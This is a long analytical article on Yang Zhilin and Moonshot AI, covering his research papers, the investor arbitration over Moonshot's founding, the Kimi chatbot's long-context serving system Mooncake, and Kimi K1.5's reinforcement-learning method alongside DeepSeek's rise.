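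Storing one segment's states for the next did not become standard either, as developers mostly trained models with longer windows instead. But researchers kept working on the idea. *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing*, a 2024 survey, describes a successor, the Recurrent Memory Transformer, which passes a few special memory tokens from segment to segment. It stores less than Transformer-XL, and the number of layers does not limit its reach.

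The idea of using relative positions has lasted best. Many later models use rotary position encoding, a method from 2021 that calculates positions differently but also makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. Yang returned to the problem of long text with the first Kimi chatbot.

### Credit for the papers

Yang and Dai share first authorship of both papers. Dai's name comes first on Transformer-XL and Yang's on XLNet because, according to the footnotes, they swapped the order each time, starting from their 2017 paper. Profiles of Yang tend to call Transformer-XL "Yang's paper", which is unfair to Dai. Salakhutdinov, Le, and the Carnegie Mellon professors Yiming Yang and Jaime Carbonell co-wrote both papers. According to Dai's thesis proposal, *Improving Deep Generative Modeling with Applications* (2019), the two professors were supervising Dai's doctorate.

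Four of XLNet's six authors, including Yang, listed only Carnegie Mellon as their affiliation, although a Packt Hub headline credited the model to "Google researchers". Le worked at Google Brain, and Dai listed both institutions. Google still played a substantial part, as the final XLNet took about five and a half days to train on 512 of Google's own AI chips, far more computing power than most doctoral students can use. The US Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation also helped fund Yang and Salakhutdinov's work.

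Paper Digest's *Most Influential ACL 2019 Paper* (2026) ranks Transformer-XL first among papers from the 2019 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference in the field. Rankings and citation counts are crude measures of Yang's ability, because researchers also cite a paper when they compare their own model with the one it describes, and every co-author gets the full count. The experiments are better evidence. By the age of 26 he had jointly led two projects that improved on the best existing results, and both teams published their code and trained models so that other researchers could check their work.

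## Recurrent AI, the founding of Moonshot and the investors' claim

Yang co-founded Recurrent AI about three years before he finished his doctorate. His co-founders, Zhang Yutao and Chen Qicong, came from the same Tsinghua laboratory, according to Pandaily's *Moonshot AI Responds to Founder Yang Zhilin Being Taken to Arbitration*. *GSR Ventures Partner Responds to Arbitration Over Moonshot AI Spin-Off* (Sun, 2024) describes the company's business as AI software for marketing and customer service. Caixin Global reports that Recurrent raised nearly $100 million from investors including HSG (formerly Sequoia China), ZhenFund, GSR Ventures and Boyu Capital.

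Recurrent almost certainly dates from 2016, though Sun gives 2019, the year Yang completed his doctorate. AsiaOne's *Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder* (2026), a Reuters report, gives 2016, and so does the company-registry data for Recurrent's Beijing firm in DoNews' *估值升至500亿美元，月之暗面为赴港上市“排雷”？*.

The registry data also show that the three founders each hold 27.19% of the Beijing firm and that Chen controls it. Yang is still a director and manager there. He and Zhang Yutao also remain directors of Recurrent's holding company, even though the company's lawyers now accuse them of enriching themselves at its expense.

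Yang first worked on very large models at Recurrent. In 2021, the company worked with Huawei's cloud division on PanGu, a Chinese-language model with about 100 billion parameters, supposedly the first of that size. PanGu had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in the Transformer-XL and XLNet papers. Yang also took part in Wu Dao, a large-model project at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Tech Buzz China lists among his former workplaces. Sun credits him with a critical role in PanGu's core technology, but neither Sun nor Caixin describes what he did on either project.

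### What Yang concluded from ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Yang told Zhang Xiaojun of Tencent News in February 2024 that he was already looking for people to form a team that day (second interview in the translated *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*). He therefore already had the idea of a new company, but the release convinced him that investors and engineers would now support one.

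Yang spent a month or two in the United States around the turn of the year, talking to people in the industry. One night he estimated how much computation he would need to train a model and serve its users, and concluded that he had to raise at least $100 million within a few months. He told few people, because he thought nobody would believe it was possible.

Yang started raising money in February 2023, while he was still in the United States, though most of the investors were Chinese. He believed he had only about a month. He said that too few investors had understood what ChatGPT meant in December or January, and that by April he would have had basically no chance. This is a successful founder's account of his own timing, and he didn't explain why April would have been too late. He thought the best time to hire was March and April, when many engineers decided that large models were the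 only thing worth working on.

Moonshot's first round raised $60 million at a valuation of $300 million, though Yang confirmed only that the amount raised was less than $100 million. A second round brought the total for 2023 to nearly 2 billion yuan (about $280 million), well above Yang's target.

Yang also had an argument for starting a new company. He said Google Brain, where he had been an intern, invented the transformer but could not have produced ChatGPT, because a research laboratory inside a big company isn't organised to build and sell a huge system. He wanted an organisation that combined science, engineering and business from the beginning. He was talking about large technology companies, but the argument would apply equally to Recurrent, which already had products and customers.

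### The founding date, the name and the aims

Zhang Xiaojun dates Moonshot's founding to 1 March 2023. This was the 50th anniversary of *The Dark Side of the Moon*, the Pink Floyd album that gave the company its Chinese name, so the date was probably deliberate. Tech Buzz China gives April, which may be when a subsidiary was registered, since Recurrent's lawyers mention a Moonshot subsidiary that existed that month. March is the better date for the company itself.

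Yang gave the name a second meaning in a 2025 remark that Tech Buzz China quotes. He said that people usually see only the lit side of the moon, and that much of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is likewise still unknown. AGI generally means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Yang told Zhang Xiaojun that AGI was the only meaningful thing to work on for the next ten years.

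He named three technical aims:

- Long context came first. Yang called it a new kind of computer memory and said that he chose it in February or March 2023, as soon as the company existed. A model that could take in a user's whole history would adapt to that user without further training.
- The next was a "world model" that handles text, images and other kinds of data in a unified way. It would need an architecture general enough to represent all of them and able to improve as developers gave it more computing power.
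- The last was AI that keeps improving without new data from people, because developers would eventually run short of human text.

In the February 2024 interview, Yang expected to reach the second and third aims in two to three years, possibly sooner, so by early 2027. He grouped the general architecture with the world model, though summaries of his aims sometimes group it with self-improvement. He described these aims a year after Moonshot was founded. Kimi's first release in October 2023 shows that long context was an early priority, but there is less evidence of how definite the other two aims were in March 2023.

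Yang rejected the label of a "Chinese OpenAI", saying that any successful AGI company would have to be global. In another translated interview, with the publication Overseas Unicorn, he said he wanted to combine OpenAI's technical idealism with the commercial approach of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. He thought AGI would ultimately cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so the company would need to earn money as well as raise it.

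### Who founded Moonshot

The Next Web (2026) names three founders of Moonshot, Yang, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, all formerly of Tsinghua. Other accounts include Zhang Yutao, the chief technology officer, and Yang has called Zhang Yutong, its president, a "co-founder". Zhang Yutao is a computer scientist who helped Yang start Recurrent, and the similarly named Zhang Yutong is a former venture capitalist who invested in Recurrent.

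| Person | Background | Role at Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Yang Zhilin | Doctorate at Carnegie Mellon; co-founder of Recurrent | Chief executive |
| Zhou Xinyu | Tsinghua; worked at Hulu and Tencent | Co-founder, model training |
| Wu Yuxin | Tsinghua | Co-founder |
| Zhang Yutao | Tsinghua doctorate under Tang Jie; co-founder of Recurrent | Co-founder, chief technology officer |
| Zhang Yutong | Tsinghua; partner at GSR Ventures | President; co-founder, according to Yang |

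LabIndex's *Moonshot AI* is the source for Zhou's earlier employers. Tech Buzz China's *ZHANG Yutao (张宇韬)* (2026) adds that Zhang Yutao was a core developer of AMiner, an academic search system, and now oversees Moonshot's technical architecture and model development.

There is good reason to count Zhang Yutao as a founder. Reuters writes that he and Yang established Moonshot, and both men are defending themselves in the arbitration over how they did it. Whether Zhang Yutong was also a founder is less clear, because she was a partner at GSR when Moonshot started, and when she joined Moonshot is part of the dispute.

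Yang and Zhou played together in Splay, Yang's student rock band, with Zhou on guitar. A popular version of the story puts the other founders in the band too. Some accounts call Wu Yuxin a bandmate, but Caixin names only Zhou and describes Zhang Yutao as a classmate. Zhang Yutong was already working at GSR when the band formed.

### The missing waivers

When Yang and Zhang Yutao left to start Moonshot, they still had obligations to Recurrent's investors. Venture capital contracts often require founders to work full-time for the company and to get consent before starting another one. Investors can give up these rights by signing a waiver.

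In November 2024, five of Recurrent's seven investors applied to the Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre for arbitration, in which a private tribunal decides a dispute instead of a court. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI 3 billion valuation overshadowed by legal dispute* (2024), the investors allege that Yang and Zhang Yutao set up Moonshot and raised money for it before obtaining these waivers.

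Pandaily names the five investors as GSR Ventures, Eminence Ventures, Boyu Capital, WestSummit Capital and Zoo Capital. DoNews lists the same five in Chinese. Caixin's machine-generated English summary includes 5Y Capital, probably by mistake. Sun includes Sequoia China, which is also unlikely because TechNode lists it among the firms that invested in Moonshot in February 2024.

Yang answered the accusations in a post that December, which Beijing Business Today's *杨植麟“另起炉灶”之争，月之暗面未明之事* quotes. He said that in February 2023 he had agreed with Chen, Recurrent's chief executive, that Moonshot would be a separate company and would give Recurrent some of its shares for free. According to Yang, there was a written record of the discussions, and Recurrent's board then approved the arrangement. Every director signed, he said, including those the investors had appointed. He said the two companies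 also signed an agreement that set Recurrent's stake and released him and Zhang Yutao from their duty to work full-time at Recurrent.

Recurrent received 9.5% of Moonshot's original shares, worth between $20 million and $30 million at the first-round valuation. Investors had put nearly $100 million into Recurrent. A person close to Moonshot told Beijing Business Today that Recurrent's shareholders got the shares immediately and were free to sell them.

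Zhu Xiaohu, the GSR partner who speaks most often for the investors, replied within half an hour that Yang had avoided all the key questions. He doesn't dispute that the directors signed. According to Sun, he says that they signed only in January 2024, more than half a year late, and that the split still lacked proper approval from the shareholders.

| Date | Event | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
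| February 2023 | Yang and Chen agree on the split | Yang |
| February 2023 | Yang starts raising money | Yang |
| March 2023 | Moonshot's founding | Tencent News |
| March 2023 | Zhang Yutong receives Moonshot shares | Zhu |
| January 2024 | Recurrent's directors sign the resolution | Zhu |
| February 2024 | Moonshot raises more than $1 billion | TechNode |
| November 2024 | The investors apply for arbitration | TMTPost, Pandaily and others |

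If Zhu's date is right, Moonshot had existed for about ten months and completed two funding rounds before Recurrent's board formally approved it. Yang gives no date for the resolution in the passages Beijing Business Today quotes, and according to his own interview, fundraising began in the same month as his agreement with Chen. The investors' basic chronology is therefore plausible. Whether there was a breach depends on contracts that are not public, and on whether approval in 2024 could make up for its absence in 2023.

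Yang's defence also relies on directors' signatures, but the waivers had to come from the investors. A director appointed by an investor can vote for a plan without necessarily giving up the investor's contractual rights. But Recurrent accepted the shares, which makes it harder to argue that the company never agreed to the split. TechNode writes that some investors reportedly objected only after Alibaba's investment had raised Moonshot's valuation, about a year after the founding. The person close to Moonshot similarly complained that the investors had not believed in the company at first and now wanted a share of it. This may explain why the investors acted when they did, but it doesn't answer the argument about consent.

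Zhu also says that Moonshot grew out of a project that Recurrent had developed internally for more than two years, which would date its origins to about the time of PanGu. Yang says he decided to start Moonshot at the end of 2022. Both accounts could be true, since Yang could have used his experience from Recurrent in a company he planned later. But using experience is different from using software or data that belonged to Recurrent, and Zhu does not identify any software or data in the statement Sun reports.

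### Zhang Yutong's shares

The most bitter part of the dispute concerns Zhang Yutong. She joined GSR in 2011, invested in Recurrent in 2016 and became a partner in 2020. TechNode reports that she played a key role in bringing Alibaba into Moonshot's February 2024 funding round while still at GSR. Reports of her departure from GSR followed in April, when Moonshot said she had not officially taken a position at the company.

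Zhu accuses her of secretly holding 9 million Moonshot shares since the company's first day, a 14% stake that was larger than the 9.5% Recurrent received. He argues that she had a duty to disclose the stake to her partners at GSR and to Recurrent's shareholders, and that hiding it invalidated the board's approval of the split. He also says GSR dismissed her for hiding it, while reports at the time said she had left to develop her career.

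Yang replied that he had invited her to join as a co-founder because he had little experience of business, strategy or fundraising. The person close to Moonshot added that she had to earn her shares over four years by meeting performance targets. That is a reasonable answer to the suggestion that she got 14% of the company for nothing, but a weaker one to the charge of concealment, because even shares she had yet to earn would have given her a personal interest in Moonshot's success. Moonshot's statement in April 2024 that she held no official position is also hard to reconcile with the claim that she was a co-founder from the start, although someone can own shares in a company without working there.

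Zhu says that Zhang Yutong signed the board resolution approving the split, which he dates to January 2024, but Reuters reports that she resigned as a Recurrent director in 2022. Both can be right only if she signed in some other capacity or kept a seat on another of the group's boards. The discrepancy matters because Zhu's argument that the resolution was invalid depends on her having had a conflict of interest as a director.

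In December 2024, Zhu told reporters that he mainly wanted a public apology from her and didn't care about the shares. He also offered to drop the claims against Yang and the rest of the founding team. Yang chose to defend her, and the case went ahead.

### Later accusations and the state of the case

By late February 2025, both sides had paid the arbitration centre, and the tribunal was in place, according to TechNode's *Moonshot arbitration case advances amid ongoing disputes* (2025). Yang had offered to give up some shares, but fewer than the investors expected. When the case began, David Morrison, the lawyer for Yang and Zhang Yutao, had said it had no legal or factual basis, according to his statement in TMTPost's *Moonshot AI Faces Arbitration by Former Investors, Defense Lawyer to File Counterclaim* (2024).

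Recurrent's lawyers expanded the accusations in a letter to Moonshot's investors on 11 March 2026. They accused Yang and Zhang Yutao of making false representations and of setting up Moonshot without permission from Recurrent's board. They also alleged that servers holding important language-model data were moved from Recurrent to a Moonshot subsidiary without authorisation in April 2023, and that other data was deleted on Zhang Yutao's instructions in September 2024. Reuters, which saw the letter, found no evidence in it for the data allegations and couldn't verify its claims.

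If Recurrent could prove the transfer, its case would be more serious than one about late paperwork, because it could argue that Moonshot began with property it didn't own. The letter also shows that Recurrent itself has joined the complaint, which is awkward for Yang because his defence relies on an agreement with Recurrent's chief executive.

Recurrent and its investors want compensation equal to another 10.5% of Moonshot's original shares, which would bring Recurrent's total to 20%. A person familiar with the dispute told Reuters that this could be worth more than $700 million at the $30 billion valuation of June 2026. That is only about 2.3% of the company's value, presumably because Moonshot has issued many new shares since 2023. The claimants are also considering a separate case against Zhang Yutong in the Cayman Islands.

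Reuters reported on 12 October 2026 that the case was still in arbitration and that Moonshot's executives were in talks to settle it, which agrees with Caixin's account of continuing negotiations over equity. MoneyWeek, apparently following The Telegraph, had written after K3's release that the two sides had settled, which was wrong, or at least premature. Reuters' sources did not know whether an agreement was close. They did not expect the dispute to stop Moonshot's planned listing in Hong Kong, but one said it could complicate the listing if left unresolved, because prospective shareholders would want to know who owns the company and how its founders obtained their shares.

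## The Kimi chatbot and long documents, 2023 to 2024

Moonshot launched the Kimi chatbot in October 2023, about seven months after the company was founded. Kimi's main selling point was that it could take in 200,000 Chinese characters at once, about as much as a novel. In March 2024 Moonshot announced a version that could take in 2 million, and so many people tried the chatbot that it went down for at least two days.

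### Why Moonshot started with long context

Yang compared long context to computer memory partly because memory had grown by several orders of magnitude over a few decades, and he expected context windows to do the same. In *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*, he describes the whole history of language models as growth in context length. Word2vec, from 2013, used about 5 words of context, early recurrent networks about 20, and transformers several thousand. His own Transformer-XL was part of this trend. With a context of one billion, he said, "today's problems will cease to be problems".

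He also expected long context to replace fine-tuning as the way to personalise a chatbot. He thought a model could pick up a user's preferences from their history much as it follows an instruction, and a rival company could not copy that history.

Adding text to a prompt is quicker than retraining a model, and it can be done separately for each user. But the company has to process all that text, or store the results, for every user. A longer window also helps only if the model uses its contents well. Yang called it "meaningless" to focus on length alone and said that reasoning, faithfulness and following instructions mattered more, according to *Moonshot AI's chatbot on course to catch Baidu's ERNIE Bot* (Dong, 2024).

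Long context also gave Moonshot a distinctive selling point. In February 2024 the company had 80 employees and was still trying to match the general ability of OpenAI's GPT-4. Yang said Kimi already did better than OpenAI's models on many long-document tasks, but he gave no test results and dismissed benchmark rankings, saying users were the best benchmark. Some users uploaded batches of CVs and asked Kimi to screen the candidates, a use the company had not thought of.

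### The claim of 2 million characters

Researchers outside Moonshot tested the 200,000-character version for *∞Bench* (2024), a set of tasks that generally require more than 100,000 tokens of input. They also tested GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and an open model. They could not connect their own software to Kimi, so they entered the test data by hand on its web page. They listed Kimi's context window as 200K, the same as Claude 2's, but Moonshot's figure counted Chinese characters rather than tokens. At roughly one and a half characters per token, Kimi's window was about 128,000 tokens.

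At that rate, 2 million characters would be about 1.3 million tokens. The evidence that Kimi could handle so much text comes from Moonshot itself, which announced the new version on 18 March 2024. According to BTW Media's *AI Moonshot states breakthrough in expanded Chinese character*, it was a beta version for invited users only, so outsiders could not easily check the claim. Fan (2024), in *Homegrown chatbot throws hat in AI ring*, gives the example of Kimi offering medical advice after processing a handbook of Chinese medicine. This demonstration doesn't show how often Kimi missed details or got them wrong in a text of that length.

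The announcement nevertheless made Kimi famous in China. Traffic began to climb abnormally at 9.30 on the Wednesday morning, and half an hour later companies that used Moonshot's models in their own software started getting errors, according to a company notice that Jiang, in *Outage hits Chinese chatbot of tech unicorn Moonshot AI*, cites from local media. Moonshot apologised. (Jiang puts the announcement on the same day as the breakdown, but BTW Media's Monday fits better with Dong's "less than 72 hours" between the two.)

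Dong reports, citing the data site AIcpb, that visits to Kimi's website and app quadrupled to 12.6 million in March. Among Chinese chatbots, only Baidu's ERNIE Bot had more visits, leading Kimi by 2.29 million.

Moonshot's lead in context length didn't last. Alibaba soon opened a free service for documents of up to 10 million characters, and Baidu promised longer conversations within weeks. Such figures are hard to compare because software can search a document and pass only the relevant passages to the model. Moonshot called Kimi's context "lossless", which suggests that Kimi passed the whole document to the model.

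### What a long document costs

Kimi runs on Mooncake, a system that Moonshot developed with researchers at Tsinghua. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) described an early version and its problems with excess demand. A peer-reviewed paper with the same main title (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) added formulas for the computing resources required and larger experiments. To protect Moonshot's secrets, both papers use a stand-in with the design of one of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The figures below are for that stand-in, and Kimi's own may differ.

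A chatbot first has to process the whole prompt. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is approximately

operations = l × (4n²d + 22nd²)

where n is the number of tokens in the prompt, l is the number of layers (80 in the stand-in) and d is the length of each token's hidden state (8,192). The first term is the cost of attention, and the second covers the rest of the network. Attention becomes the larger cost at about 45,000 tokens.

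The chatbot then needs somewhere to keep the key-value cache, the stored keys and values of all the tokens so far. Its size is

size = n × l × (2d/g) × s

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. The stand-in saves memory by letting several sets of queries share one set of keys and values, and g is the number of sets that share (8). Each stored number takes s bytes (2). For one token, the calculation is

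80 × (2 × 8,192 / 8) × 2 = 327,680 bytes

A document of 128,000 tokens therefore needs a cache of about 42 gigabytes (GB). Moonshot's test machines each had eight Nvidia A800 chips with 80 GB of memory apiece, or 640 GB in total. The stand-in's parameters would take up 140 GB, leaving room for only 11 such caches.

The next table applies both formulas to three lengths. The times are calculated for one machine running at its full theoretical speed, which real machines do not reach.

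| Prompt | Shortest processing time | Key-value cache |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 tokens | 0.7 seconds | 4 GB |
| 128,000 tokens (about 200,000 Chinese characters) | 23 seconds | 42 GB |
| 1.28 million tokens (about 2 million characters) | 30 minutes | 420 GB |

Ten times as much text takes about 77 times as long to process, and a single document of 2 million characters would fill most of a machine's free memory. Moonshot could spread the work over many machines, and its model may have been more efficient, but the figures in the table still help explain why the company limited the 2-million-character version to invited users. Most people needed far less. In an hour of Kimi conversations that Qin and colleagues sampled, the average prompt had about 12,000 tokens and the longest about 128,000.

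### Separate machines for reading and writing

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, so the limit is usually how fast the chips can calculate. In the second, called decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time for each user and has to fetch the parameters and the cache from memory at every step. Memory is then the main limit, and serving many users in one batch makes better use of the chips.

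When one machine does both jobs, they get in each other's way. If somebody uploads a novel, the machine may have to stop writing everyone else's answers while it processes the novel. Mooncake therefore gives the two jobs to separate machines. For each request, a central scheduler called Conductor chooses one or more machines for prefill and one for decoding, and the work proceeds in four steps:

1. The prefill machine loads any stored cache that matches the beginning of the prompt.
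2. It processes the rest. If there is a lot left, it divides the text into chunks, usually of more than 1,000 tokens, and several machines work on different chunks at once.
3. As it finishes each layer, it sends that layer's keys and values to the decoding machine, so most of the transfer happens during the calculation.
4. The decoding machine adds the request to its current batch and writes the answer.

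Qin and colleagues credit this separation to earlier work, including a system called Splitwise. They considered a simpler alternative, which keeps both jobs on the same machine and runs small pieces of prefill between decoding steps. They decided against it because they found it hard to keep the chips busy with prefill and still write answers quickly.

### The shared cache

Many requests begin with the same text. A follow-up question repeats the earlier conversation, and an app may put the same long instructions in front of everything its users type. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts start identically, the second can reuse the cached keys and values for the shared part without changing the answer.

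To find these matches, Mooncake divides prompts into blocks and gives each block a code computed from its text and everything before it. In one example from Kimi's records, prompts of 6,955 and 6,472 tokens had the same codes for their first 12 blocks of 512 tokens. The prompts therefore shared 6,144 tokens, which left 328 new ones to process in the second prompt.

The stored caches are too big to keep on the AI chips, so Mooncake puts them in ordinary memory and solid-state disks on the same machines, which would otherwise be partly idle. One machine can set aside about a terabyte of memory, enough for 3 million tokens. Qin and colleagues calculated that this would allow less than half of the possible reuse in most of their tests, and that nearly all of it would require room for 50 million tokens, or the memory of at least 20 machines. Mooncake therefore lets the machines share their caches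 over a fast network.

Sharing a cache makes sense only if fetching it is faster than computing it again. For a shared beginning of 8,192 tokens on a machine with eight A800 chips, this requires a transfer speed above about 6 GB per second. Mooncake's transfer software reached 87 GB per second on a network with four 200-gigabit connections per machine. At that speed, the cache for 128,000 tokens arrives in about half a second, while computing it from scratch takes at least 23 seconds.

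In an experiment with ten prefill machines, a shared cache let the system reuse up to 2.36 times as much text as separate caches did, and cut prefill computing time by up to 48%. The gains depend on what people ask. In an earlier sample of Kimi's requests, over half of the blocks were never reused, while a few were used tens of thousands of times. Mooncake copies the popular blocks to several machines so that machines don't all have to fetch them from the same place.

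The machine with the best matching cache may also have the longest queue, so Conductor estimates the total time each prefill machine would need for queueing, transferring the cache and processing the remaining text, then picks the machine with the lowest total. In a test, users waited an average of 19.65 seconds for the first token when machines were chosen at random. Choosing the least busy machine cut this to 5.27 seconds, taking each machine's own cache into account cut it to 3.58, and sharing caches between machines cut it to 3.07. Load balancing accounted for most of the improvement, but using the caches reduced the remaining wait by about 40%.

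### Turning requests away

Demand for Kimi grew much faster than Moonshot's supply of chips, so the company couldn't process every request, although research on such systems usually assumes that they will. If Conductor expects a request to miss the time limits, it returns an error message at once. This annoys the user, but Qin and colleagues argue that a request that can't finish in time should fail before it uses any computing power.

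With separate machines, a request could get through prefill and then find that the decoding machines were full, so the work on its prompt went to waste. Moonshot's first solution was to check the decoding machines before starting prefill. This reduced the waste but caused a new problem, which the engineers observed over 20 minutes in a cluster of 20 machines:

1. Both groups of machines have spare capacity, so Conductor accepts many requests and the prefill machines fill up.
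2. Those requests reach the decoding machines, which fill up in turn, and Conductor starts rejecting new ones.
3. The prefill machines run out of work. The decoding machines finish their answers and empty too.
4. Conductor accepts another wave of requests, and the cycle starts again.

Conductor was checking how busy the decoding machines were at that moment, but their load could change before prefill finished. The engineers changed it to predict how busy the machines would be after prefill. It adds the requests that will have finished prefill by then, removes those that will have finished decoding, and estimates the load from the rest. Nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be, so Conductor uses the same decoding time for every answer.

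To test this, they replayed about 23,000 real requests at double speed on 16 machines. The original method rejected 4,183 requests, early checking rejected 3,771, and early checking with prediction rejected 3,589, only 182 fewer. The system still turned away about one in six requests because better scheduling could not make up for a shortage of chips.

### How much Mooncake helped

Both papers compare Mooncake with vLLM, a widely used open-source system. In the 2024 test, each system ran on 20 machines and handled a replay of real requests. On both systems, nearly all requests got their first token within the 30-second limit. But Mooncake generated almost all of its answers at a tenth of a second or less per token, while vLLM did so for only 57%. The paper's headline claim that Mooncake handled 75% more requests appears to come from the ratio of those two figures.

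Qin and colleagues later tested three kinds of traffic on 16 machines, with different limits on the time between tokens. The table shows how many more requests Mooncake completed within the limits.

| Traffic | Average prompt | Limit of 0.1 seconds | Limit of 0.2 seconds | Limit of 0.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi conversations | 12,035 tokens | 498% | 157% | 59% |
| Tools and agents | 8,596 tokens | 64% | 42% | 22% |
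| Mixed public datasets | 15,325 tokens | 62% | 40% | 28% |

The 498% gain applies only to conversations under the strictest limit, which vLLM rarely met. For most purposes, a gain of 20% to 160% is a fairer summary. The comparison also somewhat favors Mooncake, because vLLM at the time had its own caching and method of splitting up prefill, but the researchers could test only one of them at a time.

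The best evidence of Mooncake's benefit to Kimi comes from Moonshot's operating records. According to these, Kimi could handle 115% more requests on A800 chips, and 107% more on the faster H800, than with the company's earlier vLLM-based systems. Outsiders can't check these figures, but they can repeat the experiments, because Moonshot published the anonymised request records and later much of the software. By early 2025 Mooncake ran on thousands of machines and processed more than 100 billion tokens a day.

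According to *Mooncake Disaggregated Architecture for LLM Inference*, an IETF slide presentation, Kimi was already using Mooncake to handle the surge of March 2024. If so, Mooncake didn't prevent the outage. The slides also list later successes, including a best paper award at the 2025 USENIX storage conference, adoption by Alibaba and an influence on Nvidia's Dynamo software. All of this concerns the speed and cost of Kimi's answers. The experiments used a stand-in model, so they didn't measure how well Kimi understood long documents.

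### Investors, users and revenue

Moonshot raised most of its 2024 funding before the surge in traffic. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024) records an investment of about $0.8 billion for about 36% of the company. This implies that Moonshot was worth roughly $2.2 billion, a little below the $2.5 billion in press reports. Alibaba received preferred stock, which usually gives its owner priority over ordinary shareholders if a company is sold or closes. Tencent joined in August, in a $300 million round that valued Moonshot at $3.3 billion. Caixin Global puts the total for the year at over $1.3 billion.

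The Financial Times profile in Acento mentions reports that Yang and a co-founder sold some of their Moonshot shares during an early funding round, which the company denied. The money from such sales goes to the founders, not the business. These sales are common at successful start-ups and usually harmless if the other investors know, but they can look like a lack of confidence in a company that is still spending heavily. Acento's version gives no amount, buyer or document, so there is little reason to treat the sales as established.

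Moonshot also advertised, but there is little reliable information on how much it spent. d.run's *The Rise of Moonshot from the Perspective of China's LLMs* repeats an estimate from early 2024 that attracting users cost at least 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) a day. The estimate is very rough because it includes the computing cost of answering new users' questions and relies on outside guesses about downloads. At that rate, the total would be about $10 million a year.

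By November 2024, Moonshot claimed 36 million monthly users. But an investor familiar with the figures told the Financial Times that its 2024 revenue was only $2.4 million, or about 7 cents per user. Moonshot had begun selling priority access to Kimi that spring for up to 399 yuan a year. If all of its revenue had come from people paying the top price, about one user in 800 would have been a customer.

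The revenue figure comes from one unnamed person and may be incomplete, but it would have to be several hundred times higher to approach what investors put in that year. Long context had made Kimi popular, but it was expensive to provide, and competitors could offer something similar for free. Larger companies soon overtook Kimi, and it lost many of its users in 2025.

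## DeepSeek's effect, open weights and Kimi K2 in 2025

On 20 January 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K1.5, a model that wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering. In mathematics it did about as well as OpenAI's o1, then the best-known model of this kind. On the same day DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou backed by a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, another reasoning model. R1 was slightly better than K1.5 at mathematics, and anyone could download its weights. Within a week R1 was the most talked-about AI model in the world, while K1.5 had gone almost unnoticed outside China.

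### How K1.5 learned to reason

Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, describe a simple form of reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Nobody scores the reasoning in between. Training then changes the parameters to reduce the average of

[ r − r̄ − β·log(p_new / p_old) ]²

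where r is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the average reward for all the attempts at that problem, and p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the model gives the attempt before and after the change. The number β controls how far the model may move in one update.

The formula comes from maximizing reward while keeping the model close to its previous version. The ideal model's probability for each attempt is the old probability times e^(r/β), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate that constant, because it depends on every possible answer, so the team used the average reward instead.

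Suppose the model makes four attempts and one is right. The average reward is 0.25, so r − r̄ is 0.75 for the right attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. If β is 1, the target is to make the right attempt e^0.75, or about 2.1, times as probable, and each wrong one about 0.78 times as probable. If all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, r − r̄ is 0 for each, so the target is to leave their probabilities unchanged.

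Many reinforcement learning systems also train a second network, called a value network, to estimate how promising each intermediate step is. Others search through a tree of possible next steps. K1.5 did neither. Du and colleagues wanted the model to learn to recover from mistakes, and they argued that a value network would penalize a wrong step even when the model later corrected it.

Long reasoning caused two practical problems. A few attempts ran to tens of thousands of tokens and kept the other chips waiting, so the engineers gave each round a token limit, saved the unfinished attempts and continued them in the next round. They called these partial rollouts. The model also tended to write longer and longer answers, so they added a length term to the reward:

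λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct attempt receives λ, and a wrong one receives λ only if λ is negative. If the attempts at a problem range from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens gets a bonus of 0.5 and a correct one of 6,000 gets a penalty of 0.5. A wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gets nothing, so the model cannot earn a bonus just by stopping early.

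The team also used methods it called "long2short" to transfer some of this ability to a version that gave short answers. It tried averaging the parameters of a long-reasoning model and a short-answer model, training on the shortest correct answer out of eight, and running another round of reinforcement learning with a stricter length limit. The short version scored 60.8% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, compared with 77.5% for the full K1.5.

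### Why R1 got the attention

K1.5 beat o1 on AIME, by 77.5% to 74.4%, and on a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 96.2% to 94.8%. R1 scored 79.8% and 97.3% on the same tests. Its lead over K1.5 is too small to explain why R1 became famous and K1.5 didn't, and K1.5 could also work with images, which R1 could not. Moonshot and DeepSeek used similar training methods, rewarding correct final answers and doing without a value network.

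The main difference was that DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, while Moonshot published a detailed paper on K1.5 but did not release the weights. DeepSeek also released smaller models trained on R1's outputs, offered a free app and charged other companies a small fraction of OpenAI's price. It had put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, at only $5.6 million, which alarmed investors who had assumed that leading models required enormous spending. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

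Open weights also changed the competition inside China, because a large company with an existing audience no longer needed its own reasoning model to compete with Kimi. Tencent, one of Moonshot's investors, added R1 to its chatbot Yuanbao in February.

### Yang's change of strategy

In March 2024, Kimi was second to Baidu's chatbot in visits. Reuters, using figures from the data site AIcpb, ranked it third by monthly users in August 2024 and seventh in June 2025. DeepSeek's app was among those that had overtaken it.

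Yang responded by cutting advertising sharply and dropping the K1 line of reasoning models, which Moonshot had started only in late 2024. He focused the company on training a new general model, Kimi K2, and decided to publish its weights.

Moonshot's advertising had been hard to justify even before DeepSeek released R1, because Kimi was free to use but expensive to run. R1 then attracted a much larger audience with very little marketing.

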